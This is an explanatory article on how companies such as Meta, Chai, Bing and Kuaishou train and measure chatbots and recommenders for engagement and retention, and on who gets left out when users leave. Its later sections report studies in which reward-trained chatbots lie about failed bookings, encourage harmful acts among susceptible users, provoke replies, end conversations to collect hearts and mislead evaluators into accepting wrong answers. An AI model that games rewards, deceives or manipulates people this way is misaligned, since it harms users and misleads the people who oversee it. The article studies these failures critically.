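Each version went through roughly the same cycle. Meta collected conversations from staff and users, and annotators compared alternative responses, mainly on how engaging they were. Meta trained reward models to predict the annotators' choices. It then used rejection sampling, in which several models drafted responses, the highest-scoring one for each prompt was kept if it passed a threshold, and the next version was trained to imitate those. Meta followed this with a smaller round of training to fix safety and style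 problems, and then with reinforcement learning. Finally, it ran a week-long A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group.

For the reinforcement learning Meta settled on a variant of an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and each response gets an advantage *A*, which measures how far its score is above or below the group's average. If four responses score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7, so training makes the first more likely and the last two less likely. Leaving out a correction for responses written by a slightly outdated copy of the model, training maximizes:

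E[min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)*A*)] − *β* × *D*

Here *ρ* is the response's current probability divided by its probability when the update began. The clip function holds *ρ* between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*. If *ε* is 0.2, the formula gives no further credit for a good response once it has become 20% more likely. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model, and *β* sets the penalty for drifting. Meta's reference is a running average of earlier stages of the same model, so it slowly changes as the model does. These limits keep each step small, but they don't correct a reward that favors the wrong responses.

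Meta judged the results by engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in which people used the characters at all. If the periods are days, someone who chats on three days out of seven contributes 3/7. Depth is total use divided by the number of people who used the characters at least once.

Depth can rise because people leave. Suppose five people send 20 messages each and five others send two each, which gives a depth of 11 messages per person (110/10). If a new version drives away the five light users, depth rises to 20 (100/5), although nobody is writing more. Breadth would fall, so the two measures need to be read together.

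The table gives the results for the eight versions tested after the launch. The last two columns show how often a reward model preferred the new version's responses to the old version's, first on users' conversations and then on those of Meta's staff and annotators. A rate of 50% would mean no change.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
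|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, for version 14, and 19.4% in depth, for version 13. Version 13 followed a failure, so some of its gain may be recovery. Some growth also came from pictures rather than better responses. Version 9's 1.7% gain in breadth came from adding pictures on request, and Meta considers pictures the model sent unprompted the main driver of engagement in version 10.

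### Why Meta did not reward replies directly

Meta also trained models on user behavior. One, p(continue), estimates the probability that the user will reply within ten minutes, and another estimates the probability of a thumbs-up. The ten-minute limit makes p(continue) stricter than Chai's rule in one respect, because a user who replies after a longer break counts as not having replied.

The usual loss function for a yes-or-no prediction like this is cross-entropy. If *p* is the predicted probability of a reply, and *y* is 1 when the user replied and 0 when they didn't, the loss is:

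−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

If the model predicts a 0.8 probability that the user will reply, the loss is 0.22 if the user replies and 1.61 if they don't. Training lowers the average loss by bringing the predictions closer to how often users reply. The loss doesn't depend on why a user stopped, so for the same prediction, it is the same whether the user got what they wanted or gave up.

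The user-signal models looked good for comparing versions. In a small study, they and the reward model trained on annotators' choices mostly agreed about which versions were better. Meta nevertheless judged the user-signal models unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, citing four biases that a chatbot could learn to exploit.

Users rarely press the thumbs-up button when the chatbot asks a clarifying question. They wait until it gives a concrete answer. Meta calls this delayed feedback, and found that it made the thumbs-up model prefer wordy answers over clarifying questions. Users also tend to press the button at the end of a conversation, when people are thanking each other and saying good night. This ending bias teaches the model to favor flattery, a problem Meta compares to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

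Both of these biases should be reversed for p(continue). A clarifying question invites a reply, so the model would tend to score it highly whether or not the question was needed. A warm goodbye usually comes just before the user leaves, so it would get a low score. Adding the two predictions together would cancel the errors only if the errors were the same size in every kind of conversation, and there is no reason to expect that.

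The other two biases can affect either signal. One is that the ratio of positive to negative labels differs between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. Suppose users reply to 90% of the chatbot's messages in romantic role-play and 50% of its answers to image requests, and the two types are equally common. A model is then given one message that got a reply and one that didn't, and has to identify which got the reply. By always picking the romantic one, and choosing at random when both are of the same type, it would be right 74% of the time without assessing the quality of either.

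GRPO removes some of this error by comparing responses to the same prompt, as does Chai's best-of-N selection. But a reward model that is accurate mostly because it recognizes the type of conversation has learned little about the differences between responses, and it may give a higher score to one that steers an image request towards romance.

The fourth bias is confounding context. Meta's models gave too much weight to how the user had felt earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest response. A user who has been enjoying the conversation for an hour will probably answer even a dull message, and that answer then counts in the message's favor.

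Meta still uses the signals as additional scores when ranking candidates for rejection sampling. There they can influence which responses the next version imitates, but can't keep pushing the model's scores higher. Chai had used its reward model in a similarly limited way in 2023, mainly because best-of-N selection was quick to set up.

### The failure of version 12

Version 12, from November 2024, had the highest reward-model score of any version on users' conversations, where its responses beat the previous version's 70.7% of the time. On internal conversations, the reward model scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, breadth didn't change and depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points.

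Meta attributes the problem to overfitting. Training had pushed the model towards responses unlike those the reward model had learned from, so the reward model's scores for them were unreliable. Reward models of this kind go out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in live conversations with 61% accuracy for that month's batch, but only 50–51% for the three later batches, no better than chance.

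That reward model had learned from annotators' choices, so the failure is evidence of the risk in optimizing any learned reward too hard. It doesn't show that replies are a worse reward than annotators' opinions. Meta still cites the failure as a reason not to optimize user signals directly, which seems sensible because a reward with four known biases offers more to exploit.

Afterwards Meta decided that the win rate should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and that a large gap between the two win rates should count as a warning. Meta reports that later versions kept to this limit and that growth resumed. But in the published figures, version 14 scored 68.1% on users' conversations and had the largest gain in breadth of any version, although a second reward model, which compares responses in pairs, gave it 64.0%. Version 11 also exceeded 65% and did well. Version 12 stands out much more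 for the 27-point gap between its two win rates than for the higher of the two, so the gap is probably the better warning sign.

Training on more recent prompts also helped. Meta trained two copies of a model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and one on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The copy trained on newer prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Cursor retrains its code-suggestion model every few hours for much the same reason.

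A bias can also persist when the reward model doesn't receive it as input. Meta removed all emojis from responses before scoring them, so emojis couldn't affect the scores. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying them from earlier messages in the conversation. Meta now cleans up the training prompts as well.

### Were the users better off?

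Chai measured conversation length, retries, star ratings and retention. Meta measured breadth and depth, annotators' preferences and many features of the responses. Neither company asked users whether they were glad they had spent the time, or compared sleep, work or relationships between the two groups in an A/B test.

Some of Meta's other metrics track usefulness more closely than engagement does. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, which the people who wrote those instructions would presumably welcome. But version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of hard math problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. That difference hardly matters to someone who wants a character to talk to, but it might matter to someone who asks the character for help with homework.

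Irvine and colleagues argue that the whole purpose of a social chatbot is to be engaging and entertaining, so people who enjoy it will talk for longer and come back. This is a reasonable starting point for entertainment, and a person who returns after a month has had time to think about whether to do so. But retention doesn't distinguish people who enjoy the chatbot from people who would like to stop and find it hard, and a longer conversation may only mean that the chatbot has learned to make leaving awkward.

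People use these chatbots for more than entertainment, which makes it more important to know whether they benefit. Beauchamp told Latent Space that his first bots, which offered news and recipes, attracted no one. Then his sister wrote a therapist bot, and the next day the app had 20 active users, who spent an average of 20 minutes on it. He took this as proof of demand and built the company around conversation. These figures were good evidence that people wanted to talk to a therapist bot, but they didn't measure whether the conversations helped.

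## How is retention over weeks measured and optimised, and whom does it leave out?

At Chai, the reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for Day-30 retention, so a company that wants people to keep coming back might prefer to train on retention itself. It first has to describe how a group of users shrinks over time, and then connect that decline to particular responses, which is much harder.

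### Survival curves and the hazard of leaving

A survival curve gives the share of a starting group that remains after each period. The hazard is the share of the people present at the start of a period who leave during it. If *h*(*k*) is the hazard in month *k*, the share that remains after *t* months is:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*))

In an invented example, 1,000 people start using an assistant in the same month.

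| Month | Users at the start | Users who leave | Hazard | Survival at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 140 | 14.0% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 860 | 114 | 13.3% | 74.6% |
| 3 | 746 | 94 | 12.6% | 65.2% |
| 4 | 652 | 79 | 12.1% | 57.3% |
| 5 | 573 | 67 | 11.7% | 50.6% |
| 6 | 506 | 57 | 11.3% | 44.9% |

The share of remaining users who leave each month (the hazard) falls over time. People may be growing attached to the assistant, or those with the least use for it may have left first, and either would produce the same curve.

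A company will have censored records for users who joined recently. The Kaplan–Meier estimate handles them by calculating each month's hazard only from people the company could observe for that month. Suppose half of the 1,000 users joined one month ago. After 140 people leave in their first month, 860 remain, but 430 of them haven't had a second month yet. If 57 of the other 430 leave in their second month, the hazard is 57/430, or 13.3%, and two-month survival is 74.6%. Counting everyone who hasn't left as retained would give 80.3%.

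A company can also estimate how the hazard varies with what users experienced. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), which studies how long AI agents go before ending an episode, uses a standard model for this:

log(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = *α*(*t*) + *βx*

Here *α*(*t*) is a baseline for each period, *x* describes the experience, and *β* is its coefficient. Suppose *x* is 1 for people whose first question got a wrong answer and 0 for everyone else, and *β* is 0.5. If the first-month hazard is 14% for everyone else, it is 21% for those people. But people who ask harder questions may get more wrong answers and also be more likely to leave, so *β* isn't necessarily the effect of the wrong answer.

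*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) applied a related model to the donated chat histories of 36 undergraduates. The model ranked the students well by how long they kept using ChatGPT (a concordance index of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance), but with 23 variables for 36 people, it may largely have fitted noise. Every history also ended when the student donated it, as the paper acknowledges, so a student who used ChatGPT again the next day would still count as disengaged.

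### Why retention is hard to use as a reward

Day-30 retention can only be measured a month after the first response that might have affected it. Cursor could release over 140 versions of Composer in that time, at one training cycle every five hours.

Monthly retention is also a single label for perhaps 300 responses, so it is an even poorer guide to what went wrong than one reward at the end of a Composer session. The noise averages out only over a very large number of users. If a better way of answering one type of question raised monthly retention from 86% to 86.1%, an A/B test would need about 1.9 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

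Retention also changes for reasons unrelated to the responses, such as a price rise, a rival's launch or the end of a school term. An A/B test mostly cancels these out, but not the effect of novelty, because only one group gets something new. Ordinary logs have no comparison group, so a reward model trained on them may penalize the kinds of responses the assistant gave in the month the price went up.

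### Bing's sessions per user

Search engines faced a similar choice of what to optimize. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were less relevant. Both were among the measures Bing's executives used to judge its progress.

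To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of queries into three parts:

queries = users × (sessions per user) × (queries per session)

The number of users can't decide an A/B test, because the experimenter sets the size of each group. Queries per session should usually fall when search improves, since people find the answer sooner, but they can also fall because people give up. Bing therefore adopted sessions per user as a key measure, assuming that satisfied people come back more often. It counted a session as over after 30 minutes of inactivity, the conventional cutoff.

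A hypothetical user normally has 10 sessions a month with two queries in each, for 20 queries in total. After a bug like Bing's, the user might have 9.5 sessions with 2.4 queries in each, so total queries would rise by 14% while sessions would fall by 5%. Message counts for an AI assistant are ambiguous for the same reason.

Sessions per user takes longer to measure than clicks, but much less time than waiting to see who leaves for good. For several of Bing's key metrics, including sessions per user, running an experiment for longer did not make the estimated percentage change more precise, so detecting a small change requires more users. A failure can also register as a success, since someone who gives up and tries again an hour later starts a new session.

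Bing still counts revenue but weighs it against measures of user experience, including sessions per user, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, a later textbook chapter by Kohavi, Tang and Xu.

### Kuaishou's reward for a quick return

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, trained its recommender on how soon people came back. The app already had eight models that predicted responses to each video, such as how long a person would watch and whether they would like it or comment. Each time a user requests videos, the new system chooses a weight for each of the eight predictions, adds up the weighted predictions for every candidate video, and shows the six videos with the highest totals.

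When the user leaves and later opens the app again, the system records the return time *T*, which is the gap between the last request of one session and the first request of the next. Training tries to minimize:

*T*₁ + *γT*₂ + *γ*²*T*₃ + …

The discount factor *γ*, which was 0.95 in the live app, makes later gaps count slightly less. For example, gaps of 10, 20 and 5 hours give a total of 10 + 19 + 4.5 = 33.5.

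A second model, called a critic, learns to predict this total from the user's situation and the chosen weights, so the system has a training signal at every request. Cai and colleagues applied the discount only between sessions. If they had also applied it between requests, the return time would have counted for only 8% of its full value for a request made 50 steps earlier.

They dealt with three further problems:

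- **Some people would have returned late whatever they saw.** Another model estimates how long each user is likely to stay away, and the system divides the actual gap by that estimate. A 15-hour gap scores 1.5 for someone with an estimate of 10 hours, which is worse than expected, and 0.83 for someone with an estimate of 18.
- **Frequent users return much sooner and have different habits.** Kuaishou trained separate systems for its more and less active users, so that the active ones didn't dominate.
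- **The policy changes while the company waits for people to return.** Training gives less weight to old records that differ too much from what the current system would do.

Because return times are so delayed, Kuaishou also gave the system immediate rewards for watch time and interactions, with the same weight in training as the return-time objective. It added a small bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. The system was therefore still optimised for engagement as well as retention.

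In a simulator built from public Kuaishou data, the average time to return was 1.89 days with the new method, down from 2.04 days with an older search method, and next-day retention rose from 58.7% to 61.8%. The gains in the live app were far smaller. After more than 100 days, people opened the app 0.45% more often than with the older method, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. Next-day retention rose by 0.053% and seven-day retention by 0.063%, which Cai and colleagues consider significant at Kuaishou's scale.

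Return time is a poor measure of permanent departure, because a person who never returns has no return time. Kuaishou also caps the normalized score at 3. If it expects a user back in 10 hours, it would therefore count leaving forever as no worse than staying away for 30 hours. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), a study of replies between AI agents on a social network, measures whether a reply comes separately from how fast it comes. A company could measure whether and how quickly users return in the same way.

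### Separating useful visits from impulsive ones

People may return quickly because the last visit helped them or because they feel an urge to look again. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) propose distinguishing these two reasons by how long the effect of a visit lasts. They assume that the urge fades fast and that a useful visit keeps bringing people back for longer.

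Their model is a Hawkes process, in which each visit temporarily raises the rate of later visits. At time *t*, a user's rate of return is:

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + the sum over past visits of [*α*₁*β*₁ exp(−*β*₁*s*) + *α*₂*β*₂ exp(−*β*₂*s*)]

Here *μ* is the rate at which the person would visit anyway, and *s* is the time since each past visit. *α*₁ is the average number of further visits that a visit triggers through impulse, and *α*₂ is the average number it triggers through usefulness. *β*₁ and *β*₂ are the rates at which these two effects fade, and *β*₁ is larger because the impulse effect fades faster.

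The table compares two invented visits, using the decay rates from the paper's experiments (4 and 1) and measuring time in days. The impulsive visit has *α*₁ = 0.4 and *α*₂ = 0.1, and the useful visit has the reverse.

| Time since the visit | Extra visits per day after an impulsive visit | Extra visits per day after a useful visit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |
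| Total visits triggered directly | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The impulsive visit and the useful one lead to the same number of returns, so counting returns could not distinguish them. A reward for a quick return, like Kuaishou's, would favour the impulsive visit, because the useful one has the stronger effect on returns only after about 11 hours.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a company could recover both effects from the timing and content of visits. This requires that the two decay rates differ, that the content vary enough to reveal what the person responds to, and that what a person sees not depend on when they visited before. Conversations with an AI assistant would probably break the last condition, because their content depends on what the person asks, which often follows from the previous conversation.

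They tested the method only on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. The estimates improved with more data but were very poor when the two effects faded at the same speed. Recommending items by their estimated usefulness produced the most usefulness possible in the simulation. Recommending by a mixture of usefulness and impulse, which stood in for engagement, produced little more than half as much once usefulness and impulse conflicted even slightly.

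The model can separate a fast effect from a slow one, but treating the slow one as usefulness is an assumption. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction, so a habit that kept someone coming back for months against their own wishes would look useful. They also warn against using the model simply to maximize daily users, since a company could do that by triggering a steady series of impulses.

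### Applying these methods to AI assistants

Meta has used retention to choose a reward for its general assistant, Meta AI, without training on retention directly. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from responses. They looked instead for a first-day behaviour that predicts whether people will be active between days 8 and 14.

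Meta compared how three reactions related to retention, adjusting for differences such as how many messages a person sent on the first day. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of heart reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up feedback and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. Meta chose hearts and trained a reward model to predict them. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave.

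Meta then trained new versions with this reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per group, the version that weighted hearts most received 28% more of them. Meta had chosen hearts partly because they predicted return, but people also often give them when saying goodbye, and this version learned to exploit that ending bias by ending conversations early. The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

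The link to retention was also weak from the start. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so a 28% increase brings the share to 0.128%. If the relationship were entirely causal and held at that scale, the odds of retention would rise by about 0.02%, and a product that keeps 30% of new users would keep about 30.005%. More likely, people who enjoy the assistant both give hearts and return, and persuading them to give more hearts would probably do little to make them return. Han and colleagues list training for retention itself as future work.

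Netflix (2024) describes the same risk in recommending films and series, where a model can score higher on a proxy reward while members become less satisfied in the long run. Netflix responds by revising the proxy and testing again.

### The average improves when unhappy people leave

The 1,000 users in the survival table came from two groups, each with a constant monthly retention rate. The rate is 90% for the group of 800 and 70% for the group of 200, perhaps because the assistant is worse in the smaller group's language.

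| | Group served well | Group served badly | Badly served share | Average retention over the next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 800 | 200 | 20% | 86.0% |
| After 3 months | 583 | 69 | 10.5% | 87.9% |
| After 6 months | 425 | 24 | 5.2% | 89.0% |

Average retention rises by three percentage points although the product has not improved for anyone. The hazard in the earlier table fell for the same reason. A team that started work at the beginning of the period and looked only at the average could easily attribute the rise to its own work.

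Measuring only the remaining users also understates the value of helping the people who left. Suppose a fix would raise the badly served group's monthly retention from 70% to 85%. If that group makes up 20% of new users, the fix would raise average retention among new users by 3 points. Among users who remain after six months, it would raise the average by only 0.8 points.

New users slow the second group's decline but don't restore its original share. If 80 people join the first group every month and 20 join the second, the groups settle at 800 and 67 users. The second group then makes up less than 8% of all users, even though it supplies 20% of new ones.

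Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, argues that A/B tests can mislead while a user base is moving from one balance to another. With the same fix, the total number of users would be only about 1% higher after a month, but would eventually settle almost 8% higher as the second group slowly doubled to 133. A company that stopped the test after a month would greatly underestimate the benefit.

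### When the shrinking group also counts less in training

So far the assistant has treated each group the same way every month. If the company retrains it on data from its current users, the smaller group will have less influence on the next version, which may then serve that group worse.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this process. For each group, they calculate:

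users next round = users now × *ν*(*R*) + *b*

*R* is the group's average loss, a measure of how badly the system serves it. *ν*(*R*) is the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and *b* is the number of new users. After each round, the company trains a new model to minimize the average loss over all current users.

One of their examples shows how a fair system can become unfair. Suppose half of an assistant's users want its style set at −1, for very brief answers, and half want it at +1, for very detailed ones. The assistant must use one setting for everyone, and a user's loss is the squared distance from the setting they want. A setting of 0 minimises the average loss and gives everyone a loss of 1. If the share of a group that stays is exp(−*R*), where *R* is the group's average loss, 37% of each group stays.

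Now suppose chance makes the split 60 to 40 in favour of brief answers. The setting that is best on average moves to −0.2, which raises retention to 53% in the larger group and lowers it to 24% in the smaller one. Even if both groups gain the same number of new users, the gap widens in the next round. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the equal split is unstable in this case, so any small imbalance will grow.

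Their remedy is distributionally robust optimization, which trains the model for the worst plausible mix of users instead of the current mix. In practice, the company picks a threshold *η* and minimizes the average of:

(loss − *η*)² if the loss is above *η*, and 0 otherwise

With *η* at 0.5, losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5 count as 0, 0.04 and 1, so the worst-served person counts 25 times as much as the one in the middle. The company doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, but it must assume a minimum size for the smallest group it wants to protect.

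In a simulation with two groups, ordinary training began with high accuracy for both, but in most runs accuracy for one group dropped quickly after about 300 rounds. The robust method kept accuracy at about 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested it on people, using software that suggests the next word. They trained models on 366,361 tweets, in various mixtures of African-American English and Standard American English. They paid 1,000 people to retype ten tweets written in one of the two dialects, rate their satisfaction and say whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used the answers to simulate how each group would grow or shrink.

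For African-American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English. "Retention" here means answering yes to a survey question after one short task, and the participants retyped tweets in a dialect that may not have been their own. The result is therefore good evidence that the method changes whom a model serves well, but weaker evidence about who would still use the model months later.

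Robust training can give extra weight to mislabelled data and to bad examples that people submit deliberately, because both can produce high losses. It also can't help a group that has almost disappeared from the data, because it has almost no losses from that group to weight. With implicit feedback, the company may also mistake a silent departure for a success.

Meta uses simpler rules to keep its character chatbots' training data from becoming too narrow. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 10% of the samples come from the first turn of a conversation and that no single character supplies more than 3%. The first rule retains some data from people who may have tried a chatbot once and never returned, but it does not ensure that the chatbot learns why they left.

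### Learning about people before they leave

Finding out what a new user wants usually means trying different things, and a bad attempt may drive them away. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) adds this risk to the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error. Each user belongs to a type hidden from the system, which recommends a category such as sport or economics. A click earns a reward of 1 and keeps the user for another round, but a user who doesn't click may leave for good. The system tries to collect as many clicks as possible before the user leaves.

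In their example, a user always leaves after failing to click, and the probabilities of a click are:

| | Type X (40% of users) | Type Y (60% of users) |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 50% | 28% |
| Category 2 | 40% | 39% |

A new user has a 39.4% chance of clicking on category 2, compared with 36.8% for category 1. But the best policy recommends category 2 only until the seventh round, then switches to category 1. Type X users are slightly more likely than other users to click on category 2, so their share of the remaining users grows, reaching about 44% after seven clicks. These users would click more on category 1 before leaving, once on average compared with 0.67 times for category 2.

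Switching gains less than a ten-thousandth of a click per user in this example, so the example is more useful as a warning about evidence from long-term users. A company that studied only people who had stayed for seven rounds would conclude that category 1 was best. If it then recommended category 1 to everyone from the start, it would lose more newcomers.

When the probabilities are unknown, the system has to learn them from a series of users. Ben-Porat and colleagues estimate how many clicks each complete policy earns before a user leaves, add a bonus for policies with little data, and use the policy with the highest total. For two types of user and two categories, they prove that the clicks lost compared with the best policy grow roughly with the square root of the number of users. With four times as many users, the average loss per user about halves.

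In this model, people leave only after a recommendation they didn't want. This assumption may be reasonable for a feed of articles, but it leaves out good abandonment, which is common with assistants.

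## What does a model learn to do when a user's departure counts against it?

When a company counts every departure as a failure, training favours responses that users tend to reply to. These may be better answers, but they may also be unnecessary questions or provocations.

A chatbot may discourage people from leaving because a reward taught it to, because its designers wrote the words, or because it is imitating the conversations and fiction in its training text, where people often protest when someone says goodbye. To show that a reward is responsible, researchers have to compare the same chatbot trained with and without that reward.

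### Selecting responses that get a reply

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot. They used 3.1 million of its responses and what users wrote next. For each of several signals, they trained a classifier to predict whether a response would produce it. One signal was any reply, so a response scored 0 if the user left. Two others were a reply of at least 20 words and a joyful reply of at least five words.

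BlenderBot then drafted 20 candidates for each response, and the classifier chose one, much as Chai's reward model does. Five crowdworkers compared each chosen response with BlenderBot's ordinary response. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, also checked 200 responses of each kind for particular behaviours. In the table, net preference is the share of comparisons that the chosen response won minus the share it lost.

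| How the response was chosen | Net preference | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Most probable candidate, no user signal | +3.0 | 43.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Joyful reply of five words or more | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

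Selecting BlenderBot responses that a classifier predicted would get any reply did not make people prefer them. The new responses won 32 of 100 comparisons and lost 33, although the classifier's average score rose from 0.957 to 0.999. They were also more often controversial and unfriendly. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking people into answering once more. An angry reply counts as much as a friendly one under this signal. When the researchers selected for joyful replies instead, the share of controversial responses halved.

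The rise in questions is weaker evidence about the reward's effect. Picking the most probable of the 20 candidates, without any user signal, accounted for about 10 of the 15 percentage points of the increase. The same method slightly reduced controversial and unfriendly responses, so it doesn't explain why those increased. Cursor's Composer also learned to ask unnecessary questions, but because bad edits were penalized.

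Chance might explain part of these differences. If the samples are treated as independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in controversial responses (49 instead of 34) about 6% of the time, and one as large as the gap in unfriendly responses (25 instead of 18) about a quarter of the time. It would produce a drop as large as the one from 34 to 17 with joyful replies about 1% of the time. Labelling errors could also matter. GPT-3.5's labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time on samples of 50, but even a few errors per hundred are significant when the difference is 3.5 points, as it is for unfriendly responses.

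Pang and colleagues also tried using the number of further messages the user sent, a signal closer to Chai's. Their classifiers predicted it correctly less than 60% of the time, so they dropped it. They never released the new versions to users, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have stayed longer.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) suggests that a reward for staying might also favour romantic messages and false claims of sentience. In the chat logs it studied, some of which came from very heavy users, conversations continued for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They continued for over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These correlations may not be causal, since people already absorbed in a long conversation may be more likely to turn it romantic.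 But a reward model learns from correlations, so it could score such messages highly whether or not they cause anyone to stay.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning instead of best-of-N selection in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They based the reward on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, not on whether users left. (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, who studied mobile search, are a different team.)

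The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the chatbot talked to users simulated by another language model, which also supplied the feedback. An algorithm called KTO, which learns from examples individually labeled good or bad, then made the chatbot more likely to give responses like those that had received good feedback.

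Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Some simulated users wanted to book travel, but the booking software returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to mark the chatbot down for admitting the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. Others told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as using drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them, so it learned to encourage them.

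Many real people would not reward that, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users giving such feedback. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It identified the susceptible users from hints in their background descriptions, such as being easily convinced. The result held even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

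An example with invented numbers shows why such a small group matters. Suppose 80% of ordinary users and 30% of susceptible ones give good advice a thumbs-up, while 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones give harmful encouragement a thumbs-up.

| What the chatbot does | Average approval when 2% are susceptible |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 30% = 79.0% |
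| Encourages everyone | 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 11.6% |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 90% = 80.2% |

Targeting earns the most approval, and the company would see an apparent improvement of 1.2 points. Standard tests may not expose the problem either. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored the same on public tests for flattery and toxicity as it had before training.

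Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour by adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harm, but they improved the chatbot's scores on the public tests. The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

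Because the starting chatbot mostly behaved well, the comparison shows that the reward caused most of these changes. The exception is political flattery, which was already common before training and became more common. The comparison doesn't show how often real users would give such a reward, because the researchers designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable.

The same arithmetic would apply to a penalty on departure if pressure made a few people stay and drove others away, but Williams and colleagues did not test this. When they rewarded results up to ten turns ahead, which is closer to what a departure penalty requires, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with looking one or two turns ahead. They attribute these results to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

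### Gaining trust without becoming more reliable

An assistant can also keep users by convincing them that a wrong answer is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used stand-ins for human approval as the reward and, again, did not use departures.

One model answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model trained on human judgements of either similar arguments or chatbot responses in general. Another model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two easiest tests, because pilot studies had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

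Wen and colleagues then paid people to judge answers from before and after training, with more pay for correct judgements. The 35 readers had three minutes per question, and the 10 student programmers had ten minutes per program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
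| Stories, judgements of chatbot responses | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

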